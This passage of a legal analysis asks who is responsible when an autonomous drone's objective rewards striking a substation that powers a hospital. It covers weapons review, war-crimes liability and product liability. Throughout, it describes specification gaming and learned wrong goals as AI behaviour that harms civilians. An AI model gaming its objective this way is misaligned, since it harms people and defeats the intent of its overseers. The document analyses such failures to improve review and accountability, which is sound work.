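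The comparison is less useful when nobody knows about the characteristic. Gunners expect unguided rockets to scatter and can measure by how much, but no one had thought to measure how often the drone attacks substations. The judges were also deciding whether a man was guilty of particular attacks, not whether a state had reviewed its weapon properly. The case supports calling the drone's behaviour a characteristic but gives little guidance on how hard a reviewer should have looked for it.

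### Before the weapon enters service

If the reviewer misses the gap in the score, he approves the drone without conditions, and the behaviour goes unclassified because it isn't in the file. The approval is mistaken, but the state has not necessarily broken Article 36, which prescribes no method of review.

Whether a state can defend its review depends largely on how easily the reviewer could have found the problem. Buchan says reviewers must understand the technology well enough to do the job and will often have to work closely with technical experts. If the scoring rule fits on one page and nobody on the team read it, the state will struggle to defend its review. Pacholska's view that a state can be responsible for overlooked design failures would apply here. The state has a better defence if a trained weapon behaved well in a wide range of sensible tests.

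Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. He would not let reviewers approve a weapon just because they had found nothing wrong with it, since a good test record without a technical explanation may owe more to luck than to judgment. If the experts can't satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the armed forces can't lawfully use the weapon at all. This is a sensible response to specification gaming, because a reviewer can know that a planner is good at finding unexpected plans without knowing what the next one will be. It could also rule out a lot of the AI that armed forces want to buy.

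The commander can cite an unconditional approval as a reason for trusting the drone, which makes his mistake at the first substation look more reasonable. The state can't do the same, because its own officials gave the approval.

Suppose testers see the drone attack a substation before the review is finished. If they call it a random fault, they will add it to the failure rate, and the reviewer may decide that the rate is low enough. If they trace it to the score, the reviewer learns that it will happen wherever the same choice arises. The second commander needed to know only that the behaviour would recur, but reviewers also need to know its cause to write good conditions for missions that haven't happened yet.

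The simplest outcome is that the reviewer sends the drone back for engineers to change the score. Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer whom Buchan quotes, recognises that changing a weapon's construction or instructing its users can make it acceptable. Changing the score also helps a commander who has not read the instructions.

If the ministry wants the drone as it is, the wording of the condition matters a lot. "Do not use near hospitals" would fail, because the substation may be several kilometres from the hospital it supplies. "Use only against radars with their own generators" would work if commanders could find out how the enemy powers its radars, which they often can't. Removing substations from the permitted targets would prevent the strike the testers saw, but not a strike on a pumping station that the radars shared with a town. Limiting the drone to attacking the radars themselves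 would prevent both strikes, but would take more munitions.

Refusing approval is right if the testers keep finding new plans of this kind after each fix, because there is then no good reason to think the list of conditions is complete. Even one confirmed case would make it very hard to justify approving the drone without conditions, since Article 36 requires the state to identify circumstances in which its use would be unlawful, and the testers have found one.

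### The American directive

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The drone would not be exempt, because it searches for enemy radars.

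The directive still counts a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed" as a failure. The more natural reading is that falling short of either standard is enough, though a manufacturer might argue that the drone performed as designed and so didn't fail. The definition also includes a loss of "intended functionality". Malfunction is only one of the causes it lists, and the substation strike fits best under another, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". However, that description draws attention to the substation, when it would be more useful to examine the score.

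The 2023 definition of "unintended engagement" covers strikes on things the commander did not intend to target. It also covers unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Excessive harm to the patients would count as such damage even if the commander had been happy for the drone to attack the substation.

Several of the directive's requirements could have exposed the gap before the first launch. Before development, officials must verify that the system's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The directive gives a weapon's logic for selecting and engaging targets as an example of what to examine. An official who took this requirement seriously would have had to ask about the patients, whom the drone's score left out.

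The directive also requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can't list in advance what they haven't anticipated, so the requirement makes sense as an instruction to look for surprises, for instance by having people try to think of situations in which the score would reward a bad plan. The substation plan was certainly unanticipated, though one could debate whether it was "emergent", since it comes from a simple sum.

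The directive aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, so some failures remain possible. It expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for random faults, but the drone's average risk could be acceptable even if harm were nearly certain at sites with a shared substation.

The directive also requires tests to show, before the armed forces receive the weapon, that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct "unintended system behaviors" discovered later. This phrase describes specification gaming better than "failure" or "malfunction" does. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor changes in its design or surroundings that might call for more testing.

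A new senior review is necessary when a modified version differs so much from the approved weapon in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside the earlier approval. Discovering that the drone attacks substations changes none of those things, so it doesn't by itself require a new senior review. Rewriting the score might require one because it changes the algorithm, though a small correction would probably stay within the original approval. Even a small correction would still need testing, so a programme manager worried about delay could find it easier to leave a known problem in place than to fix it.

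The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver provision doesn't mention the separate duty to carry out a legal review, so that duty still seems to apply, and the legal review may be the only one left.

### A changed weapon or new knowledge?

Suppose the armed forces have fielded the drone, it has hit its first substation, and investigators have traced the strike to the score. Lawyers disagree about whether the state must review the drone again.

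Buchan reads Article 36 as a duty to review "new" weapons, and he counts an existing weapon as new only if someone materially changes it. For example, software that defends a network needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. He therefore rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their service lives.

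He contrasts this with Australia's guide, which extends legal review from a weapon's inception to its use in service, and with an article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders. Sanders and Copeland had argued in the ILA Reporter in 2020 that the traditional method was not enough for autonomous weapons and that reviewers needed to be more involved in the early stages, including design, programming and training. Copeland's later article for the Lieber Institute describes three stages, in which reviewers inform designers about the law, decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and then monitor whether it remains lawful in service.

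The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since monitoring a weapon is not the same as repeating the whole review. But it matters for the substation drone, because the drone hasn't changed and its score still ranks the two plans as it did when the programmers finished it. Investigators learned something new about the drone, but that probably doesn't make the drone itself "new" under Buchan's test.

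A weapon that goes on learning after it enters service is easier to classify. If its software adjusts itself during a campaign and it starts attacking substations as a result, a reviewer could reasonably treat the new behaviour as a material change, even though no engineer touched the software. Annual reviews would help only if each one covered what the weapon might learn before the next, so engineers might have to limit how much it could learn between reviews.

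Ordinary software updates cause a different problem. Participants at a symposium described in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side has to update its software, sometimes within hours. The update may look minor, but a weapon that has learned to recognise tyre-covered tanks might also start attacking lorries carrying tyres. Buchan accepts that commanders and their legal advisers can carry out reviews in the field, but doubts they will have the technical knowledge for complex AI.

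His reading has the advantages of following the treaty's text and sparing the few qualified lawyers from having to re-examine weapons that nobody has altered. But he allows one exception that weakens the case for treating the drone's approval as settled. Buchan says a state must carry out a new review if its legal obligations change, for example because it joins a new treaty, and Lawand also lists such weapons among those that need one. The weapon in that case is physically unchanged, so it is hard to see why a discovery about the weapon shouldn't also require a new review.

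Buchan could answer that the law has changed in his exception, whereas the facts about the drone were the same all along. That is true, but it suggests that the original approval was wrong from the start, because the state had to determine whether the drone's use would be unlawful in some circumstances and did so without knowing what the drone would do. On this view, the state should correct its first review and does not need to treat the drone as a new weapon.

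The treaty doesn't clearly require states to review a weapon again when new evidence of harm comes to light. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty's review provision, suggested in a 2016 briefing that states set up procedures to trigger such a review. The group drew the idea from a study of other kinds of regulation and presented it as an improvement to current practice, so the briefing is weak evidence that the duty already exists.

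However the dispute turns out, officials who know about the substation have to restrict, repair or withdraw the drone, whether or not they call this an Article 36 review. The ICRC says parties to a conflict must determine whether their weapons can be used lawfully and must also make sure they use them lawfully. Buchan similarly thinks the general duty to respect the law of war requires states to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield and to limit the use of weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances.

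Even Buchan's narrower test would probably require a new review if headquarters read the investigators' report, decided that cutting the power was a good way to silence radars, and told commanders to send drones routinely for that purpose. Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and Buchan defines a method as the structural way in which armed forces use a weapon, as opposed to a tactic in a particular fight. The drone's software would be unchanged, but attacking shared power supplies would now be the expected use, so the reviewer would have to consider the effect on the hospitals.

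## Can the person who wrote the objective be guilty of a war crime?

A state can break a treaty by approving a dangerous weapon even if none of its officials commits a crime. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries only human beings, so its prosecutor can't charge the drone or the company that built it for the substation strike. No court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system when the international lawyer Marta Bo wrote *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), so any answer is partly a prediction.

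### What a prosecutor must prove

Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, a prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act, a guilty state of mind, a recognised way of taking part in the crime and a link to an armed conflict.

The two relevant crimes are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Nobody has to die for the first to be a crime under the Rome Statute, but Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, as Bo explains in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*. The second fits the attack on the substation better, because the substation was arguably a military objective. The ordinary rule of proportionality doesn't include the word "clearly", so a strike can be unlawful without being criminal. The Rome Statute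 also lists the second crime only for wars between states.

Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so an engineer can intend a blackout in this sense without wanting it.

Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through someone else, or take part by ordering or encouraging it. Helping with the crime, for example by supplying the means, also counts if the person does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Superior responsibility is a separate form of liability for leaders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. For any war crime, the conduct must also have taken place in the context of an armed conflict and been connected with it.

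Most of this is easy to prove against a commander who enters the mission objective. He launches the drone himself, during a war, against enemy radars. He would also find it hard to argue that the attack wasn't his. Bo reports that another international lawyer, Paola Gaeta, has questioned whether an attack caused by the failure of an AI system is the user's act at all, but the drone with the original score doesn't fail in that sense, because it silences the radars he sent it to silence.

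He is therefore guilty if he knew that the drone would choose the substation, that the hospital depended on it, and that the harm to patients would be clearly excessive. If he did not know but should have, he may have broken the duty to take precautions, but that breach is not in itself a war crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomous weapons draw attention to this gap in the criminal law.

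An engineer is much further from the strike. She wrote the score at a desk, perhaps years earlier, and she launched nothing.

### When is the strike the engineer's doing?

Seixas Nunes argues in *Scapegoats!* that designers and programmers should be considered potentially liable for war crimes, and criticises other scholars for making scapegoats of commanders or of the weapons themselves. Bo examines in more detail when it would be fair to hold programmers liable, asking whether the programmer had causal control over what the weapon did.

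Lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. If the engineer had included a small deduction for harm to the patients, the drone would have gone to the radars instead, so the omission made a difference. But the commander's decision to launch and the operator's choice of a search area that included the substation also made a difference, so this test isn't selective enough.

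Bo narrows it to cases where the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and where preventing that risk was part of her job. Bo takes these ideas largely from national criminal law and from scholars who want to apply them to international crimes, where theories of causation are less developed.

She then uses them to sort the things that can go wrong. If a weapon misidentifies a target because of an inadequate algorithm, the programmer could be responsible. If the error comes from training data that somebody else mislabelled, that person may be responsible. If the weapon is hacked or jammed, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have foreseen the interference and protected the weapon against it. The programmer may not be responsible if the weapon fails because the enemy changed tactics in ways that were hard to foresee.

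The programmer seems responsible for the gap in the drone's score because it is in the algorithm, but it is hard to assign blame by job if the written requirement told her to save munitions and avoid striking civilian objects, and nobody had the task of considering indirect harm. She can say that the hospital's electricity was never part of her job, and the official who wrote the requirement can say that he knew nothing about scoring. Bo thinks that programmers may need to work closely with military lawyers to turn the law of war into code. That would at least give someone the job of considering harm to the hospital's patients.

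Goal misgeneralisation is harder still. Bo assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about the reliability of training data and machine learning to owe a duty of care over it, but accepts that this may change. Her assumption is getting harder to defend, since researchers have published many examples of trained systems learning the wrong goal. Even so, an engineer who knows that this happens to some systems doesn't necessarily know that her drone has learned to wreck power equipment.

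### Weapons finished before the war

An engineer who did foresee the strike may have a simpler defence, which is that there was no war when she wrote the score. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack raised this problem in *Mind the Gap*, their 2014 article about whether developers can be liable for war crimes. They write, as quoted by the website Rethinking SLIC, that a highly autonomous weapon could "partly or fully displace combat personnel from the roles they have traditionally occupied". If software takes over choices that soldiers used to make, this raises the question of whether the people who wrote it should answer for those choices as soldiers do.

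Unlike soldiers, who make their choices during the war, developers may finish their work years before it starts. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* cites McFarland and McCormack, who point out that developing a weapon in peacetime, or in the lead-up to a war, does not meet the requirement that the conduct overlap in time with the conflict. Peretko adds that a prosecutor may face the same obstacle with the people who procured the weapon.

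This can produce arbitrary results. If two engineers write the same bad score for the same bad reason, one the week before a war starts and the other the week after, the first may escape liability because of the date.

Bo answers first that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict, as the engineers who kept modifying the Patriot in 1991 did. She also argues, more ambitiously, that in some cases a programmer's control begins with the programming and continues until its effects appear on the battlefield, so an engineer who finished work in peacetime could still be exercising control during the war.

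The second answer seems weaker, because the Rome Statute's test depends on when the conduct took place, and an engineer who retired before the war did nothing during it. A prosecutor would have a stronger case based on something she did after the war began, such as approving an update or telling a commander that the drone attacked only radars.

It may be easier to hold an engineer liable as an accomplice. Arguably only the main offender's conduct has to be linked to the war, so she could be liable for help she gave in peacetime. But she can be an accomplice only if the main offender is guilty, and the commander in the first substation strike had no idea what the drone would do.

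### Is taking a risk enough?

Suppose an engineer runs 200 simulated missions and sees that in 4 of them the drone mistakes a bus with a satellite dish on its roof for a mobile radar. She delivers the software without mentioning this. Months later a drone attacks a bus and kills the passengers.

She didn't want this to happen, and she wouldn't have expected it on any particular mission. But she knew there was a 2 percent risk and exposed other people to it. In law, recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Some legal systems use a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees that a harmful result is possible and accepts it.

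On a strict reading of Article 30, foreseeing or accepting a risk is not enough for guilt. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) takes this view and cites the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in which the ICC declined to extend liability that far. On this reading, the engineer would be acquitted because she did not know that, in the ordinary course of events, the drone would attack a bus.

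The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted Milan Martić over the rockets fired at Zagreb, took a broader view. Bo reports that it accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks under Additional Protocol I. The Protocol requires the accused to have acted "wilfully", which Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) can mean intent or recklessness, depending on the violation.

Bo says it is still debated whether recklessness is enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. She warns that if it isn't, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the expected cases, since few engineers set out to kill civilians. That is a good reason to change the law, but weaker evidence of what the law is now. The Statute includes the word "intentionally" in its definition of the crime of attacking civilians, and it requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and resolve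 any ambiguity in favor of the accused. The ICC therefore seems more likely to decide that recklessness is not enough. A national court that applies the Protocol, or its own criminal code, might convict the same engineer.

Even a court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt would have to decide whether the risk was justified. Bo points out that states haven't agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. A 2 percent risk to buses might be harder to justify if the engineer could have removed it in an afternoon.

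The dispute has less effect on the substation case. For the crime of causing excessive civilian harm, both the Rome Statute and the Protocol require knowledge that the harm will follow, so a prosecutor would have trouble relying on awareness of a risk instead.

### Four states of mind

Suppose that the engineer finished the original score during the war and that the commander launched the drone in good faith, so that the only open question is what the engineer knew.

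In the first version, she wants hospitals to lose power. She knows that they share substations with the enemy's radars, so she leaves indirect harm out of the score. The innocent commander has committed no crime for her to assist, so the prosecutor would argue that she committed the crime herself, through him. Article 25 allows this even if the other person is not criminally responsible. Her lawyer would reply that the ICC looks for control over the crime, and that she did not decide whether or when the drone would fly. The prosecutor has a good answer to this, which is that she had secretly decided what the drone would attack.

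In the second version, she does not want to harm the patients but knows that they will be harmed. She has worked out that the drone will choose the substation wherever a single strike on it would silence all the radars, and she has seen from the target list that every such substation supplies a hospital. She is therefore aware that the blackout will occur in the ordinary course of events. The prosecutor must still prove she knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, which depends on how much military advantage each strike was expected to bring. An engineer in a distant office may not know this. Bo observes that programmers of autonomous weapons may have to adjust target settings before or during an operation, and an engineer who does this for a particular mission will know much more about the expected advantage.

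If the commander knew too, the engineer might be his accomplice instead. But the Rome Statute requires her to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, so a court might acquit an engineer who knew what the commander would do but had no wish to help him. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only knowledge from accomplices.

In the third version, she sees the behaviour in testing and says nothing. Her guilt depends on how well she understood what she saw. In the drone example, the 10 wrongful test strikes came at the only 10 sites where the radars shared a substation with a hospital. An engineer who noticed this pattern has the knowledge that the crime requires, because she knows what the drone will do at the next such site. She lacks that knowledge if she read only the total and saw a 2 percent failure rate.

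If she approved the software after the tests, the prosecutor can rely on that approval as an act, but if she only watched the tests and said nothing, the case is about an omission. Bo notes that such cases require a legal duty to prevent the harm, and that the court has to work out what would have happened if the person had acted. For example, a warning from her might have changed nothing if the ministry had already ignored three similar ones.

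In the last version, the engineer never thought about hospitals. She may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough for a war crime, even for those who would accept recklessness. Crootof argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can or should be held criminally liable. By contrast, many countries punish negligent killing on the roads, but that doesn't always lead to a case against the company that programmed the car. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with a form of negligent homicide and dropped the investigation into Uber.

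The same pattern applies if the score is sound but another engineer is responsible for the drone's memory chips. A faulty chip can move the search area over the substation, where the software treats all power equipment as military.

| State of mind | Engineer who wrote the score | Engineer responsible for the chip | Does she have the knowledge the crime requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the blackout | Leaves out the patients on purpose | Fits a chip she knows will fail | Yes, if she expected it to happen |
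| Knew it would follow | Knows the drone will choose the substation | Knows the chip always fails in hot weather and moves the search area over the substation | Yes, if she also knew the harm would be clearly excessive |
| Saw it in testing | Sees some strikes on substations | Sees some corrupted coordinates | Only if she understood that it would happen again |
| Never thought of it | Overlooks indirect harm | Overlooks the weakness in the chip | No |

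The score problem is specification gaming and the chip problem is a malfunction, but the last column is the same for both. An engineer who knows that a chip will fail is at far greater legal risk than one who wrote a bad objective without realizing it.

The cause of the strike can still affect what people are likely to know. An engineer who knows that a random memory fault affects 1 launch in 1,000 can be almost sure that some launch in a large programme will go wrong, but 99.9 percent sure that any particular launch won't. Prosecutors normally have to tie a charge of this kind to a particular attack, so her near-certainty about the programme probably doesn't count. But an engineer who understands the gap in the score can predict individual strikes, so specification gaming is in some cases easier to prosecute than a random malfunction.

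### When each author knows only part of it

Several people shape a real objective, and each may know something different. Suppose the official who wrote the requirement knows that the enemy's radars run on the public electricity supply. The programmer knows that the score ignores indirect harm, and a tester has seen the drone attack power equipment. The commander knows that the local substation supplies a hospital. Together they know enough to predict the strike on the substation, but none of them could predict it alone.

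A prosecutor can't combine what the four people knew and attribute all of it to one of them, or assume they acted jointly just because they worked on the same weapon. If they had agreed on a plan to black out hospitals, dividing up the work would not protect them, because joint commission covers people who contribute to a common plan in different ways. But dividing up the work does protect people who never shared what they knew with each other, even if they were careless in not doing so.

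If the tester emails the programmer, copies in the official, and mentions both the public electricity supply and the strikes on power equipment, all three may now know enough to expect strikes on substations that civilians depend on. The prosecutor would still need to show that they read and understood the email, and that they knew enough about the likely harm and military advantage. Such evidence is less likely to exist if an organisation keeps its teams apart, whether for security or to save time.

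Bo and colleagues say it remains unclear when developers, or the people who acquire a weapon, would be taking part in a war crime through what they do or fail to do. In a later article, Bo asks the same question about the officials who carry out legal reviews. A reviewer who understood the score and approved the drone anyway might know more than anyone else involved.

Ordinary air strikes already have a version of this problem. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a mistaken strike can believe the fault lay elsewhere. The commander relied on the casualty estimate, the person who prepared it felt pressure to keep the number low, and both can blame the intelligence. An autonomous weapon adds programmers, data labellers and testers to the people who can believe this.

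### Is the accountability gap anything new?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics exaggerate the problem of the accountability gap. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that human warfare has one too. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime. Neither does a soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, as long as he had no reason to suspect a fault. Heller would worry about autonomous weapons only if their gap were larger than the one in human warfare, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets.

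Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but objects to treating it as inevitable. She argues that people call something a mistake when it was the predictable result of how an armed force chooses its targets. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps. Armed forces publish little about human error, and a strike may result from a bad label, a rushed operator and a poor classifier together, which makes it hard to assign to either gap. She expects courts to focus more on failures of supervision and foreseeable risks. She notes that blame in aviation tended to stay with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and that commanders could end up in the same position.

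In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that armed forces will often combine people and machines. He defends the comparison between them as an empirical matter and argues that a state should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. He doesn't return to the question of who should be punished.

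Some invented figures show how Heller and Bo differ. Suppose soldiers carry out 10 unlawful strikes in 1,000 missions, 8 by honest mistake and 2 as crimes. Drones carry out 6 in the same number of missions, and nobody is criminally responsible for any of them. The number of strikes without a guilty person falls from 8 to 6, so the gap narrows by Heller's measure. But the share of unlawful strikes that no court can punish rises from 80 to 100 percent. Heller's case for the drones is that fewer civilians die. Bo would still want to know why nobody answers for the six strikes, and whether someone could have prevented them.

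Heller's cruise missile is a good comparison for the random memory fault, because even a careful investigation may find nobody to punish. The comparison is less convincing for the gap in the score. Even if nobody can be held accountable for the strike on the first hospital, someone may be accountable for the second, once people have read the report.

### Proposals from 2026

Some lawyers want courts to stretch the existing categories. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) mainly discusses software that recommends targets for people to approve, such as the Lavender and Gospel systems that Israel used in Gaza. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow conviction without proof of a guilty mind. They propose instead that courts treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that developers, procurement officers and operators, as well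 as military commanders, could answer for it. They would also recognise "digital co-perpetrators", so that people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely could be liable as accessories.

The second idea would cover the engineer who saw the strikes in testing and kept quiet, if judges were willing to treat delivering the software as relying on it. It would not cover the engineer who never thought of hospitals, which seems fair. But "more likely" describes a risk, so the proposal raises the dispute over Article 30 again. Scharf and Bazzy say that judges can make these changes without new rules. That may be optimistic, because the court's statute forbids judges to extend crimes by analogy. States could settle the matter more securely by amending the statute. The idea of a digital subordinate is also hard to apply to most developers, because they have no authority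 over how the weapon is used after delivery.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako expects programmers to argue that they could not have anticipated a failure in combat, especially if the weapon uses deep learning that they don't fully understand. He wants states to require logs and more interpretable models so that courts can judge whether the harm was foreseeable.

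Logs would help establish what the drone did, but not whether the engineer had noticed that the score left out the patients. To establish that, a prosecutor would need the test reports, the names of the people who received them, and anything those people wrote to each other before they approved the software.

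## Is the manufacturer liable if the weapon met its specification?

The patients' families may want compensation more than prison sentences, and the company that built the drone can probably afford to pay. They could sue the company for a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages, without having to prove a guilty mind. The engineer who never thought about hospitals committed no war crime, but her carelessness could still cost her employer a lot of money. Much of the case law on weapons makers is American, so suppose the United States bought the drone and the families sue there.

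### Manufacturing and design defects

American lawyers already make a distinction similar to the one between malfunction and specification gaming. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A product built exactly as intended can still have a design defect. The usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm.

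A damaged memory chip in a single drone is a manufacturing defect. The original score looks like a design defect, since engineers could have added a deduction for harm to the patients, though this would have required three more munitions. In ordinary product law, a company can't defeat a design-defect claim just by proving that its product met the specification, because the claim doesn't depend on any departure from the specification.

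### The helicopter hatch

Companies that supply the armed forces have a further defence. In April 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards, so the company would have breached it by building the one he wanted.

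In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (Scalia, 1988), the US Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning starts from the government's own immunity. Congress allows many tort claims against the United States, but not claims over choices left to officials' discretion, such as the design of a weapon. If victims could sue the maker over the same design, the maker would raise its prices and the government would still pay.

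The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has pointed out that officials can approve a specification without writing it. The contractor's engineers can therefore write the weapon's entire objective, and their company can still escape liability because officials approved it. This is a problem for the claim that blame passes to whoever wrote the objective, because under *Boyle* the supplier's liability depends much more on who approved it.

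### Eleven miles of wire

The defence doesn't cover manufacturing defects, so the two sides often argue over whether a defect is one of design or manufacturing. Captain Theodore Harduvel died in November 1982 when his F-16 hit a mountain ridge in South Korea. His widow's experts thought wires had rubbed against other parts until they shorted out, which cut the power to his flight instruments while he was in cloud. General Dynamics, which built the F-16, blamed a reaction to his medication. A jury found the company liable for both manufacturing and design defects and awarded $3.1 million.

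Powell (1989), in *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation*, overturned the award. He distinguished an "unintended configuration" from an intended one that produces unwanted results. The F-16 was the first fighter with all-electric controls and had more than 11 miles of wire, so chafing was a risk in every one. He concluded that the widow had described a typical F-16, not a badly made one. Air Force engineers had reviewed the electrical design in detail before production, and the Air Force had kept buying the aircraft after learning about chafing in 1979 or 1980. All three conditions were met, so the company was not liable.

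Powell treated a short circuit in flight as the result of a design defect because the weakness ran through the whole fleet, though most people would call it a malfunction. If the drone's memory fault came from one chip that left the factory damaged, the supplier has no defence under *Boyle*. Barksdale, an appeals judge, reversed a ruling for the maker on the manufacturing claim for a similar reason in a case about a McDonnell Douglas aircraft. But if officials approved a model of chip that corrupts 1 launch in 1,000 in every drone, the supplier can argue, as Powell did, that the fault is a design defect, and may well win.

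Powell also made it harder to prove a manufacturing defect. Florida law lets a jury infer such a defect if an accident destroyed the product and the victim can rule out other causes. He refused to apply this rule because accidents often destroy military equipment and the inference would undermine the defence. Families who sue over a munition that destroyed its own memory would face the same difficulty.

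### Did anyone approve the score?

Suppose officials approved only the drone's written requirement, which was to silence enemy radars, use as few munitions as possible and never strike civilian objects. This requirement describes a result and leaves the method to the supplier. Scalia explained why the defence doesn't cover such cases with the example of an air conditioner. If the government orders a unit with a certain cooling capacity and doesn't specify how to build it, the maker can fulfil the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the same example in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026).

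The supplier could argue that this contract did restrict the method, but the argument seems weak. The contract asked for as few munitions as possible, and with a deduction for the patients the drone would use four where one would do, so the supplier could compare the missing deduction to the outward-opening hatch. But the contract didn't tell the supplier to save three munitions whatever happened to a hospital. The engineers made that choice themselves, without noticing, when they wrote a score with no term for indirect harm.

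The supplier is in a better position if it sent officials the score and they approved it, because a formula with three numbers is about as precise as a specification can be. But *Boyle*, in a passage that *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc* quotes, says the first condition is meant to ensure that a government officer considered "the design feature in question". The families would argue that no officer could have considered a term that was missing from the formula.

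The supplier could counter with a decision about the crash of a Marine Corps Osprey. According to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*, the plaintiffs argued that the government should have approved the specific effects of sand on a system in the aircraft. The judges disagreed because officials had approved detailed specifications and drawings, and a contractor doesn't need consent for "every possible defect".

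The outcome probably depends on how carefully officials looked. If they examined the score the way the Air Force examined the F-16's wiring, the supplier has the better argument, even though they missed the same thing its engineers did. If a manager signed the file without opening it, the approval looks more like the "rubber stamp" that, as Powell noted, another court had found insufficient. This is odd from the patients' point of view, because a careful review that overlooks the hospital protects the supplier better than a careless one.

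The supplier can easily meet the second condition here, because the drone followed the approved score exactly. A supplier is therefore much better off after specification gaming than after a one-off malfunction. The cause of the strike matters more to this defence than it does under the rules of attack or in a war crimes trial.

### Behaviour that came out of training

Powell distinguished the two kinds of defect by asking whether a flaw is a one-off or runs through a whole product line, and whether the maker intended the configuration. He treated these tests as equivalent, and for the F-16's wires they gave the same result.

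The drone that learned to wreck the nearest large piece of power equipment is hard to classify. The habit looks like a design defect because every drone with the same trained software has it, but it also looks like a manufacturing defect because no engineer intended it. A court would probably fall back on Powell's reason for distinguishing the two, which was to protect choices that the government had made. If officials approved the scoring and the list of exercises but never saw what the drone had learned, they made no choice about power equipment for the court to protect. They did make one if they watched the drone attack substations in trials and accepted it anyway.

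A scoring rule for training states precisely what engineers will reward, but a buyer who wants a precise description of what the weapon will do has to ask for it separately. For example, the contract could require that the drone attack only the radars in every test where the radars share a power supply with civilians. A drone that then attacked the substation would clearly not conform to the contract.

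A more general promise might not help the families. Harduvel's widow relied on a military specification that prohibited wire chafing on all aircraft. Powell thought such a broad instruction couldn't make every chafed wire a manufacturing defect. A requirement that the drone "comply with the law of war" is at least as broad, so the supplier could argue that the drone met its specification even though the strike was unlawful.

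The table gives the likely results for five causes, assuming that the supplier hid nothing from the government.

| Cause of the strike | Likely label | Can the supplier use the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| One damaged memory chip | Manufacturing defect | No |
| A fault-prone chip in every drone | Design defect | Yes, if officials approved that chip |
| A programmer's plus sign in place of a minus | Probably a manufacturing defect | No, if officials approved a minus |
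| No term for indirect harm | Design defect | Probably, if officials reviewed the score itself |
| A habit learned in training | Unclear | Only if officials approved the behaviour, or something close to it |

The plus sign is in every copy of the software, which would normally suggest a design defect. But Powell thought that failing to conform to a specification was another way of describing defective manufacture, and here the code contradicts the document that officials approved.

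### What the supplier had to disclose

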